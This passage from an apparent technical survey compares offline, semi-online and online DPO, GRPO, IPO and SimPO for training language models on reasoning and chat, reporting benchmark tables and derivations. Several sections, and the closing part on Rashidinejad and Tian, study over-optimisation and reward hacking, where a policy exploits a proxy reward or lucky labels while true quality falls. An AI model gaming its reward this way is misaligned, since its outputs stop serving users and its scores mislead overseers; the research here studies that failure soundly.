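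Training on the calculation pairs alone had the clearest effect on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Qwen2's accuracy rose from 42.1% to 45.5%, compared with 42.6% for DPO and 42.9% for Step-DPO. Those pairs included extra problems that Lin had made harder by using larger numbers, and GPT-4 supplied the corrections. The gain may therefore come more from practice with large numbers and a stronger model's corrections than from SimPO's loss.

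## How often to generate new solutions: offline, iterative and online training

Iterative RPO generates new solutions once per round, but the DPO loss doesn't require that schedule. A developer could instead generate every solution before training starts, or generate new ones after each weight update. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this range with one number, $s$. A copy of the model generates the solutions, and it receives the latest weights after every $s$ updates.

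| Regime | s | Model that writes the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | ∞ | The starting model |
| Iterative | One pass over all the problems | The model from the end of the last round |
| Semi-online | Fewer updates than a full pass | A recent copy of the policy |
| Online | 1 | The current policy |

In their mathematics experiments, each update used 64 problems out of about 257,000, so a round of iterative training would have taken about 4,000 updates. Their semi-online runs instead refreshed the generating model every 10 or 100 updates.

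### The cost of stale and fresh solutions

Old pairs become less useful as training progresses because the policy's own text looks less and less like the text it trains on, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

DPO can use old solutions, or another model's, because its loss does not depend on where they came from. GRPO is less flexible. It is based on PPO, which corrects for slightly old samples by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Lanchantin and colleagues note that the proof behind this correction assumes a separate advantage for each token, whereas GRPO gives a whole solution one advantage, so they ran GRPO only with $s = 1$.

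Generating new solutions is slow because a model writes them one token at a time, while it can process all the tokens of a finished solution in parallel. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) identifies this sequential generation as the bottleneck of the overall training process. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) likewise finds that it accounts for a major part of the computation at every scale tested.

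Refreshing the generating model more often adds waiting time, but not necessarily more solutions. If the model writes eight solutions each time a problem comes up, the total is the same for $s = 1$ and $s = 100$. With $s = 1$, however, the GPUs that write solutions wait for each update, and the GPUs that train wait for the next solutions. With $s = 100$, the generating model can work on all 6,400 problems of an interval in parallel while training proceeds. Lanchantin and colleagues expect the time saved to grow with $s$ but give no timings, and it depends heavily on the software.

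### Results on mathematics

Lanchantin and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (2024) on problems from the NuminaMath collection. The table gives the percentage accuracy averaged over 50 solutions per test problem, with standard errors in brackets. MATH500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH, and AMC23 has 40 competition problems.

| | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
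| Before training | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

Refreshing the solutions every 100 updates beat offline DPO by 5.2 points on MATH500 and by 2.9 points on NuminaMath, where the gap is about four times its standard error. Refreshing more often brought no clear gain. The four runs with refreshed solutions are within 1.7 points of each other on MATH500, about one standard error of the difference, so we can't rank them from these scores. The standard errors also exclude variation between training runs, and the study covers only one starting model.

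The GRPO result uses groups of 8 solutions. GRPO scored 55.7% on MATH500 with groups of 4 and 57.6% with groups of 12, so changing the group size affected the score more than switching between online DPO and GRPO.

The offline run kept its original reference model, while the semi-online and online DPO runs replaced theirs at every refresh. The 5.2 points could therefore come from fresh solutions, the updated reference model or both.

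### Results on instruction following

A second set of experiments helps to separate the two, because its reference stayed fixed in every run. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same model on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A learned reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses were paired. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-corrected win rates.

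| | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

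Online DPO scores 12 to 30 points higher than offline DPO, and updating the reference model during training can't explain any of that gap. The ranking among the methods that generate new solutions during training is much less certain. On Arena-Hard, GRPO ranks last of the four when GPT-4-1106 is the judge and first when GPT-4o is.

Training on chat or mathematics did not transfer well to the other. Training only on chat lowered MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, and training only on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, from 32.0% to just 36.2%. Mixing both kinds of prompt in every batch gave 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on chat first and then mathematics, the scores were 54.7% and 71.9%. The reverse order gave 33.3% and 78.8%.

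### Stability, entropy and response length

DPO runs often diverged suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced the problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size plus epsilon, so when epsilon is tiny, even a gradient that is nearly all noise produces a full-sized step. If a weight's gradient is typically $10^{-5}$, raising epsilon from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ cuts the step to about a tenth. On the chat task, $s = 100$ was also too unstable to use. With only 1,000 prompts, 32 updates make a full pass, so the model would have trained on the same responses about three times between refreshes.

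On mathematics, the entropy of the next-token distribution fell sharply in GRPO and in all the refreshed DPO runs. The model became much more certain of each token, although the average length of its solutions stayed about the same. Offline DPO showed no such fall, but its entropy was measured on training solutions written by the starting model, so the measurement could have missed a fall. Lower entropy matters for further training because a model that writes nearly the same solution every time rarely produces both a right and a wrong one. Lanchantin and colleagues added an entropy bonus to the loss at several strengths, but could not keep entropy stable throughout training.

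The most striking failure occurred in online DPO on mathematics with a fixed reference. Responses became extremely short and accuracy on validation problems fell. At the start, the model's shorter solutions were more likely to be right, so the chosen responses tended to be short. Training on them presumably made each batch shorter than the last. Refreshing the reference prevented the collapse, and solutions then grew gradually longer. This is surprising if the reference is meant to keep the policy close to where it began, since a fixed reference should do that better than a refreshed one.

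Lanchantin and colleagues also tried several changes to the loss, none of which helped much. Adding the NLL term from Iterative RPO brought no benefit, which they attribute to the chosen solutions not losing much probability in their runs. Pairing every right solution with every wrong one, instead of using one random pair per problem, made no substantial difference, and neither did adding the GRPO loss.

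### What a moving reference does

If every round solves the KL-penalised problem exactly, the effect of moving the reference is easy to derive. With the previous policy as the reference, round $t+1$ gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting the same formula for $\pi_t$, then for $\pi_{t-1}$ and so on back to the starting model $\pi_0$, gives

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/T)}$$

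So $T$ rounds have the same effect as one round with $\beta$ divided by $T$. In the earlier example, three rounds with $\beta = 1$ took accuracy from 30% to 90%, and a single round with $\beta = 1/3$ would do the same. If the reference had stayed at $\pi_0$, every round would have had the same target of 54%, even with newly generated solutions.

The derivation assumes that the reward stays the same, that each round reaches its optimum and that the model can represent any distribution over responses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also makes the last assumption in its analysis of repeated GRPO updates, but it keeps the KL penalty tied to the original reference, so the rounds do not compound in the same way.

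Real training falls far short of these assumptions. With $\beta = 0.1$, one exact round would multiply the odds of a right solution by about 22,000, raising a 1% success rate on a problem to 99.6%. The first round of Iterative RPO used that $\beta$ and raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.6% to 73.1%. Rounds evidently end well before the optimum, and the learning rate and number of updates probably limit the policy's movement more than $\beta$ does. The experiments with different values of $s$ support this. Over 1,000 updates, the reference moves 100 times with $s = 10$ and 10 times with $s = 100$, a tenfold difference in the effective $\beta$, yet the scores were about the same.

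DPO on correctness labels also departs from the derivation because the labels imply an infinite reward gap rather than a gap of 1. The ideal policy therefore generates only correct solutions for any $\beta$.

The exact formula also leaves out the number of solutions a model must write before it finds a correct one. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) compares this number with and without refreshes. For a problem with a 1% success rate, a fixed model needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one correct solution. If the success rate rises from 1% to 2.7% and then 6.9% over three exact rounds with $\beta = 1$, about 85 attempts in total are enough. But in practice, a problem without a correct solution yields no pairs, so any improvement on it before the first success must come from training on other problems.

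*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the same $\beta/T$ rule and tests the equivalence by comparing resetting the reference with simply lowering $\beta$. The two behaved as the rule predicts when scored by the reward model used in training, but resetting the reference was significantly better on the true reward. The formula can't explain this difference because it gives the same final policy in both cases, so the paper looks for the cause in the path that training takes.

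### Why online DPO resembles GRPO

Suppose GRPO samples two solutions to a problem, one right and one wrong. The rewards are 1 and 0, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. On the first update after sampling, before any clipping, and leaving out the KL penalty and any division by length, GRPO moves the weights along

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

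DPO moves the parameters along the same difference in log-probability gradients, but multiplies it by $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$ instead of ½. Just after a reference refresh, the policy and reference are identical, so the margin is 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is then 0.05. If $s = 1$ and the reference moves at every refresh, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs on mathematics, the factor is 0.05 for every update. Online DPO then takes the same direction as two-solution GRPO, and the constant factor acts like a different learning rate.

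The resemblance extends to larger groups. If a share $p$ of a group's solutions is right, the GRPO gradient is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big[\text{mean gradient of right solutions} - \text{mean gradient of wrong solutions}\big]$$

where each gradient is that of a solution's log-probability. Pairing every right solution with every wrong one under DPO gives the same difference of means when all the margins are 0. This makes it less surprising that combining the two losses changed so little.

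DPO and GRPO start to differ once the policy moves away from the reference. DPO then gives less weight to pairs it already orders correctly, while GRPO keeps the advantages fixed and uses clipping to limit the change. The original GRPO also divides each solution's contribution by its length. Lanchantin and colleagues left this division out because they found training less stable with it.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) describes a similar argument from Wu and colleagues, who treat GRPO as a form of contrastive learning related to DPO. They argue that groups of two responses preserve GRPO's objective and give unbiased gradient estimates. The estimates are noisier, but training on more problems per batch can compensate.

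Small groups do waste more problems. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, only 18% of groups of two contain both a right and a wrong solution, compared with 57% of groups of eight. When Lian trained models on a number puzzle called Countdown, larger groups gave steadier training and higher accuracy. This would contradict Wu and colleagues only if the smaller groups also had proportionally more problems in each batch.

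### Iterative DPO against reinforcement learning

If the updates are so similar, iterative DPO should come close to reinforcement learning while using less compute. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, using Qwen2.5 models from 2024. One round of training on the model's own right and wrong solutions raised Qwen2.5 7B's average over four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 63.0%. The same training raised Llama 3.1 8B's average only from 25.4% to 25.7%. Tu and colleagues suggest that Qwen already checks and revises its own work, and that training strengthens this habit, which Llama lacks. Llama's small gain can't reflect a general limit, because Lanchantin and colleagues gained 11 points with the instruction-tuned version of the same model and a much larger set of problems.

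In their next experiment, the generating model and a reward model improved together. The reward model scored each step of a solution, and the lowest step score counted as the solution's score. In each round, the best- and worst-scoring solutions formed the DPO pairs. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, then checked the steps of about 7,500 new solutions from the updated model, and the reward model was trained on those checks before the next round.

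The generating model's average score on four tests rose from 56.7% to 62.7%, 64.0% and 65.8% over three rounds. The reward model's score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, rose from 73.6 to 80.0. Both models improved, but it is less clear that they improved each other. After the first round, the generating model was no better than the one trained on plain correctness labels (62.7% against 63.0%). Using each new reward model instead of its predecessor to choose among 64 solutions raised accuracy by at most 1.1 points. Tu and colleagues do not report a run with a frozen reward model, which would show how much the updates contributed.

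The comparison with reinforcement learning comes from a separate experiment. Tu and colleagues ran six rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5-Math 7B with 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, using only correctness labels and no reward model. Scores nearly stopped rising after three rounds, so the researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and then 1.2 to get more varied solutions. The reinforcement learning projects in the comparison, SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR, used the same base model and training problems.

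| | Before training | Iterative DPO | SimpleRL-Zero | PURE-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.8 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |
| Minerva Math | 15.4 | 35.3 | 33.5 | 36.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 25.6 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 41.9 |
| AMC23 | 37.5 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| AIME24 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| Average | 32.0 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 47.7 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that iterative DPO matches reinforcement learning. The overall averages support this, but AMC23 has only 40 problems and AIME24 only 30, so a single problem changes those scores by about 3 points. On the three larger tests, iterative DPO averages 49.0%, about the same as one reinforcement learning run, SimpleRL-Zero (49.4%), but below the other, PURE-VR (52.8%).

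Iterative DPO used much less compute than two reinforcement learning projects, PURE-VR and SimpleRL-Zero, but it is hard to tell how much of the saving comes from the method. It took less than a day on four A800 GPUs, with 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and 1 hour of training per round. PURE-VR took a day on eight A100s, which are similar chips, and SimpleRL-Zero took a day and a half on 32 of the faster H100s. The gap between the two reinforcement learning projects is far larger than the gap between PURE-VR and DPO, so software and settings must matter a great deal. Tu and colleagues themselves expect DPO to fall behind in long, large-scale training because it explores too little.

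### Practice in 2026

Reinforcement learning with checked answers is now the standard way to train large reasoning models. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* calls GRPO a dominant method, and Besta and colleagues note that recent systems often use GRPO-style training because it needs no value network. They class DPO and its iterative versions separately, as offline methods. In 2025, Tu and colleagues described iterative DPO as a low-cost option for organisations that don't need the best possible performance. PACE and TELLER, both from 2026, fit that description, since they train models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

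*iGRPO* (Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2026) describes three successors to GRPO. Dr. GRPO removes the divisions by solution length and by the group's standard deviation. GSPO applies clipping to whole solutions instead of single tokens. DAPO changes the clipping limits and adds a sampling rule that drops problems whose solutions are all correct or all wrong, then samples other problems until the batch is full. However, Lian got the best results with that rule turned off.

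iGRPO itself has the model write several drafts, adds the best one to the prompt and trains on its attempts to improve on that draft. It beat GRPO with the same number of sampled solutions, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 85.6% of AIME24 and 79.6% of AIME25. The "iterative" in its name refers to this redrafting and not to rounds of preference pairs.

The distinction between online and semi-online training has also become less sharp. *RePO* (2025) reduces the computation GRPO needs for sampling by training on stored solutions alongside new ones. Besta and colleagues describe asynchronous systems that can train on solutions from a slightly older policy, with a fixed limit on its age. In effect, these systems run reinforcement learning with $s$ above 1.

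Other researchers try to get the benefits of iteration without generating new responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that part of iterative DPO's advantage on chat data comes from the separate preference model that labels new responses. Their offline method, DP3O, trains such a model on the existing pairs and uses its estimated probabilities as soft labels, so a pair might be treated as 80% likely to be in the right order instead of certain.

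They tested it on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and used another reward model in place of human judges. The win rates are averages over comparisons with the starting model and with the preferred responses in the data.

| | Win rate | With 45% of labels flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

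Zhang and colleagues call DP3O comparable to iterative DPO, but it closes only about half of the gap. It is much more robust to bad labels. With 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO got worse each round, falling from 19.3% to 12.8% and then 11.3%, because an unreliable preference model kept labelling its new pairs.

The method is less useful for mathematics. According to Zhang and colleagues' analysis, soft labels reduce noise in the loss only when preferences are uncertain, and a correctness checker always ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one. The checker can also label new solutions without a preference model, so the remaining advantage of iteration is the new solutions themselves, which an offline method cannot supply.

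## Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, over-optimisation was easy to see because the proxy reward model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. DPO, IPO and SimPO train no reward model, and an offline run never scores a new response, but the loss still acts as a proxy. It measures how well the policy's implicit rewards rank the responses in each preference pair, and training can keep improving that ranking after the policy's own responses have stopped getting better. In June 2024, Rafailov and colleagues looked for this pattern in three losses.

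### Win rate against distance

The three losses were DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss drops to zero once the margin between the two implicit rewards reaches 1. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of $\beta$ for each loss and size. They first fine-tuned each model on the task, then made one pass over 92,000 pairs of summaries. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. Each win rate therefore has a sampling error of about 3 points, but the overall pattern comes from 63 combinations of loss, size and $\beta$.

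A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model. For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The same pattern appeared within single runs. Runs with a small $\beta$ tended to do best after a quarter of the pass through the data, then got worse while the KL divergence kept rising. At 128 pairs per update, a quarter of the pass is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The exact peak is uncertain because each run had only a few checkpoints. Every pair is new to the model during a first pass, so repeated examples can't have caused the decline.

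At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the larger models, scored lower and began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO degraded less than DPO and SLiC, and with the largest model its score declined little or not at all. It also moved less from the reference than the other two methods at the same $\beta$, so part of its advantage may be that it stopped before reaching the peak.

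A second set of runs, using Google's Gemma 2 2B and a helpfulness and harmlessness dialogue dataset, showed similar trends for DPO and SLiC. The pattern is therefore not limited to Pythia or to summaries, but Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test larger models.

### The fitted law

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also described these win rates:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

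The slope of the curve is $a - b - b\log d$, which is zero when $\log d = a/b - 1$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the peak is at $d = 2.72$, a KL divergence of 7.4. At $d = 7.39$, a KL divergence of about 55, the gain $R$ is back to zero.

This curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well. We therefore can't determine from these data which of the two laws is right. The law is also of limited use for deciding when to stop a new run, because a developer would need $a$ and $b$ in advance, and Rafailov and colleagues obtained them by fitting finished runs.

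### Why better ordering does not mean better responses

Rafailov and colleagues found that training statistics were a poor guide to over-optimisation. They compared the win rate with how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs of responses. For DPO and SLiC, there was little or no correlation. For IPO, there was a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss was no better at predicting the win rate.

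Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, help to explain this. They call the ranking accuracy contextual preference accuracy. It counts how often the policy has made the preferred response more likely relative to the other one, compared with the reference model:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} > \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

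They prove that a DPO loss close to its minimum guarantees an accuracy close to its maximum. With correctness labels, a pair in the wrong order has a loss of at least 0.693, so an average loss of 0.1 means that at most 14% of pairs are in the wrong order. But this bound can hold while both responses in a pair lose probability, as in the earlier three-response example, and it doesn't show which other responses gain that probability. Wills and colleagues therefore say that this accuracy alone does not establish better responses.

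They also identify an error that a larger model can't remove. DPO gives every response a single score, so its predictions for two pairs of responses can determine its prediction for a third. If it predicts that A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, it must predict that A beats C 88% of the time. If the judges prefer A to C only 60% of the time, no set of scores matches all three figures, even though the judges' ordering is consistent. This error matters mainly for human preferences. A correctness checker's preferences are simple, but the theory for this kind of error doesn't cover them, because they are certain and the theory assumes that no preference is certain.

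Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that the pairs leave the policy too much freedom. There are vastly more possible responses to a prompt than pairs, and the loss doesn't depend on how the policy divides probability among responses that appear in no pair. To isolate the effect, they trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree. They fine-tuned it on three paths and then gave it one preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto paths absent from its training data, at each of three values of $\beta$, and repeated DPO runs ended with different distributions. Because the experiment deliberately used far too little preference data, it shows that the losses permit this behaviour but not how much of it to expect in a language model.

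A second explanation looks at individual tokens. One can read a DPO-trained model as estimating the value $V$ of each position in a response from the values $u(t)$ of the possible next tokens:

$$V = \beta \log \sum_t \pi_{\text{ref}}(t)\, e^{u(t)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives a probability of 1% to a token that never appears at this position in the training data. The policy wrongly assigns it a value of 1 and correctly assigns 0 to all the others. This error raises $V$ by 0.02 when $\beta = 1$ and by 0.54 when $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore makes the estimate depend heavily on the most overvalued token, even if it is rare. This would explain over-optimisation without any new samples, though Rafailov and colleagues don't measure the effect directly.

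### The role of length

Length was a plausible cause of over-optimisation, since Park and colleagues had already found that DPO exaggerates small differences in length. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well the length of each trained model's summaries predicted their implicit reward. The relationship was much stronger in the smallest model than in the two larger ones. It was also stronger in models that had stayed close to the reference, which suggests that a policy with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference, relies on the simplest features first.

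They then added Park and colleagues' length penalty to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate, but the model still over-optimised, perhaps more than it had without the penalty. This fits the earlier finding that length mattered most at small KL divergences from the reference model. Quality fell at large divergences, so length is unlikely to be the main cause of the fall.

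### The argument from certain labels

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, which first appeared in October 2023, had already argued that DPO's restraint can fail completely. This is the argument behind IPO, and it has four steps:

1. DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which a response's chance of winning is $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap.
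2. Suppose the chosen response always wins. The function $\sigma(\Delta)$ approaches 1 only as $\Delta$ goes to infinity, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.
3. The optimal policy converts the gap into relative probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\, e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

4. With an infinite gap, the right-hand side is zero for every value of $\beta$. The optimal policy never produces the rejected response, however strongly the developer meant to penalise movement away from the reference.

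For human preferences, the second step is the weak point because people often disagree. But a small dataset can hide the disagreement. If 80% of people prefer a response, three judges will all choose it 51% of the time, and a dataset with one label per pair never shows any disagreement. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think ordinary RLHF suffers less than DPO because developers regularise its reward model, which keeps the reward gaps finite, while DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

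Correctness labels satisfy the second step by design, however much data there is.

$\beta$ doesn't matter in the limit, but the limit can still be harmless. If right solutions have an infinitely higher reward than wrong ones, the optimal policy for the KL-penalised problem removes every wrong solution and keeps the right ones in the reference model's proportions. Its KL divergence from the reference is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the reference model's success rate. This is 1.2 for a problem that the reference model solves 30% of the time and 4.6 for one that it solves 1% of the time, so the policy stays fairly close to the reference.

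On a finite set of pairs, any policy that never writes the rejected solutions reaches the same minimum of DPO's loss as this policy, even if it mostly writes wrong solutions that the pairs don't contain. Labels that treat preferences as certain are therefore dangerous mainly when data is limited.

### IPO's target and SimPO's margin

IPO changes what the policy maximises. DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. IPO maximises the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always carries some weight. The resulting loss on a pair is

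$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. Take a prompt with only two responses, equally likely under the reference model, where the first always wins. DPO's optimal policy gives the first response a probability of 100% for any coefficient. IPO's gives it 99.3% with $\tau = 0.1$, 62% with $\tau = 1$ and 51% with $\tau = 10$.

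Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference by training tiny policies that chose among three responses for 18,000 updates. When one response beat the other two, DPO put all the probability on it regardless of the coefficient, while IPO stayed near the reference if the coefficient was large. They didn't train any language models, so the runs by Rafailov and colleagues are the more informative test of IPO.

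SimPO's target margin $\gamma$ looks like IPO's target but works differently. The table gives each loss at several gaps, with a coefficient of 0.1 for DPO and IPO, and $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ for SimPO. The gap is $h$ for DPO and IPO, and the difference in average log-probability per token for SimPO. The target gap is 5 for IPO and 0.5 for SimPO. DPO has no target, so its column uses IPO's gaps.

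| Gap | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.693 | 25 | 1.313 |
| At the target | 0.474 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Twice the target | 0.313 | 25 | 0.313 |
| Five times the target | 0.079 | 400 | 0.018 |

IPO's loss rises steeply once the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses passes its target, but SimPO's loss keeps falling, as DPO's does. SimPO's target margin only shifts the loss curve, so the argument about DPO when preference labels are certain also applies to SimPO, except that SimPO has no KL penalty that could become ineffective.

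IPO's finite target only partly solves the problem, because the preferred and rejected responses can still both lose probability. In the tree experiment, IPO moved probability to unseen paths much as DPO did.

### Early stopping, small learning rates and the NLL term

Ordinary training runs end far from the infinite gap on which the argument depends. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to limit the overfitting. The gradient on a pair also shrinks as its margin grows. As a rough calculation, if the margin on a single pair grows at a rate of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, reaching a margin of 8 takes 52 times as long as reaching 4. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, $\beta$ still clearly affected how far the policy had moved by the end of the pass, for DPO as well as IPO.

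If $\beta$ was still having an effect, the infinite optimum can't fully explain why quality fell after a quarter of a pass through the data. Too much freedom on responses outside the preference pairs seems to explain such an early decline better.

Early stopping also needs a reliable signal, which neither the loss nor the ranking accuracy provides. Choosing when to stop is easier in mathematics, where developers can sample solutions to held-out problems at each checkpoint and grade them. Chat developers need a human or model to judge the responses.

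A small learning rate similarly reduces how far the policy moves in a given number of updates. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, halving SimPO's learning rate prevented most of Llama 3 8B's loss of accuracy on GSM8K. But a small learning rate doesn't limit the total distance, so several rounds of slow training can still move the policy far, especially if the reference moves as well.

The NLL term favours giving the probability taken from rejected solutions to the chosen ones, when it could otherwise go anywhere. As the calculations on displacement showed, this effect is weak for long solutions when the term is averaged over tokens. The term also doesn't limit the gap, because the combined loss still falls as the rejected solution's probability approaches zero.

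### An entropy bonus in online training

Removing the reference model should make drift harder to control, and Çağatan and Akgün tested this in online reinforcement learning. They had connected SimPO to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, so they trained Pythia models with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. The task was again to summarise Reddit posts. A learned reward model scored each summary, and the total reward was

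$$r_\phi(x, y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The experiments covered six coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5, and GPT-4o-mini judged the models' summaries against the dataset's. The outcome depended on the learning rate and, less predictably, on the model's size.

| Learning rate | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Over-optimised | Over-optimised | Over-optimised |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Over-optimised | Stable |
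| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | – | Over-optimised | – |

With a KL penalty, training worked at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the entropy bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its starting point at either of the lower learning rates, whatever the coefficient. The 1-billion-parameter model improved at 10⁻⁷, but it improved about as much with the coefficient set to zero, so the bonus did not account for its stability.

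The KL penalty and the entropy bonus respond to drift in opposite ways. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference, which pulls the policy back. The bonus grows when the policy generates text to which it assigns low probability. If the average log-probability per token falls from −0.5 to −2, a bonus with a coefficient of 0.5 rises from 0.25 to 1, which encourages further movement in the same direction. The bonus rose in the over-optimised runs and fell in the stable ones.

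Çağatan and Akgün tried two changes to check this account. Clipping each update very tightly did not prevent the 2.8-billion-parameter model from failing, so overly large steps were not the main problem. Reversing the sign of the bonus, so that the policy received more reward for text to which it assigned high probability, prevented over-optimisation in the 1-billion-parameter model at 10⁻⁶ with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1. It did not produce stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model with any of these coefficients. The bonus evidently contributed to the failure, but removing it was not enough for the larger model.

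They ran each configuration once, so, as they acknowledge, chance could partly explain why the middle-sized model was unexpectedly the least stable. The collapse across all six coefficients is harder to attribute to chance.

These runs do not directly test SimPO repeated over several rounds. Repeated SimPO would form new pairs each round and train on its logistic loss with a margin, without adding an entropy bonus to a reward. With correctness labels, it would also need no learned reward model. The theoretical connection holds for the optimum of an idealised problem, without SimPO's length normalisation and margin. Summaries of at most 53 tokens are also very different from a chain of thought, and Çağatan and Akgün do not claim that their findings transfer to reasoning.

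SimPO's lack of a term that pulls the policy back towards a fixed model is still a concern, since each round would start from wherever the last one ended. Testing whether this matters would require running several rounds of SimPO and DPO on the same problems and measuring the KL divergence from the first model after every round.

### POWER-DL and two kinds of error

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) distinguish two types of reward hacking that arise by chance when a limited dataset has few comparisons involving a response. In Type I, a poor response happens to win, so training makes it too likely. In Type II, a good response happens to lose, so training damages a model that was already good. They use "reward hacking" broadly, to include a policy misled by unlucky labels.

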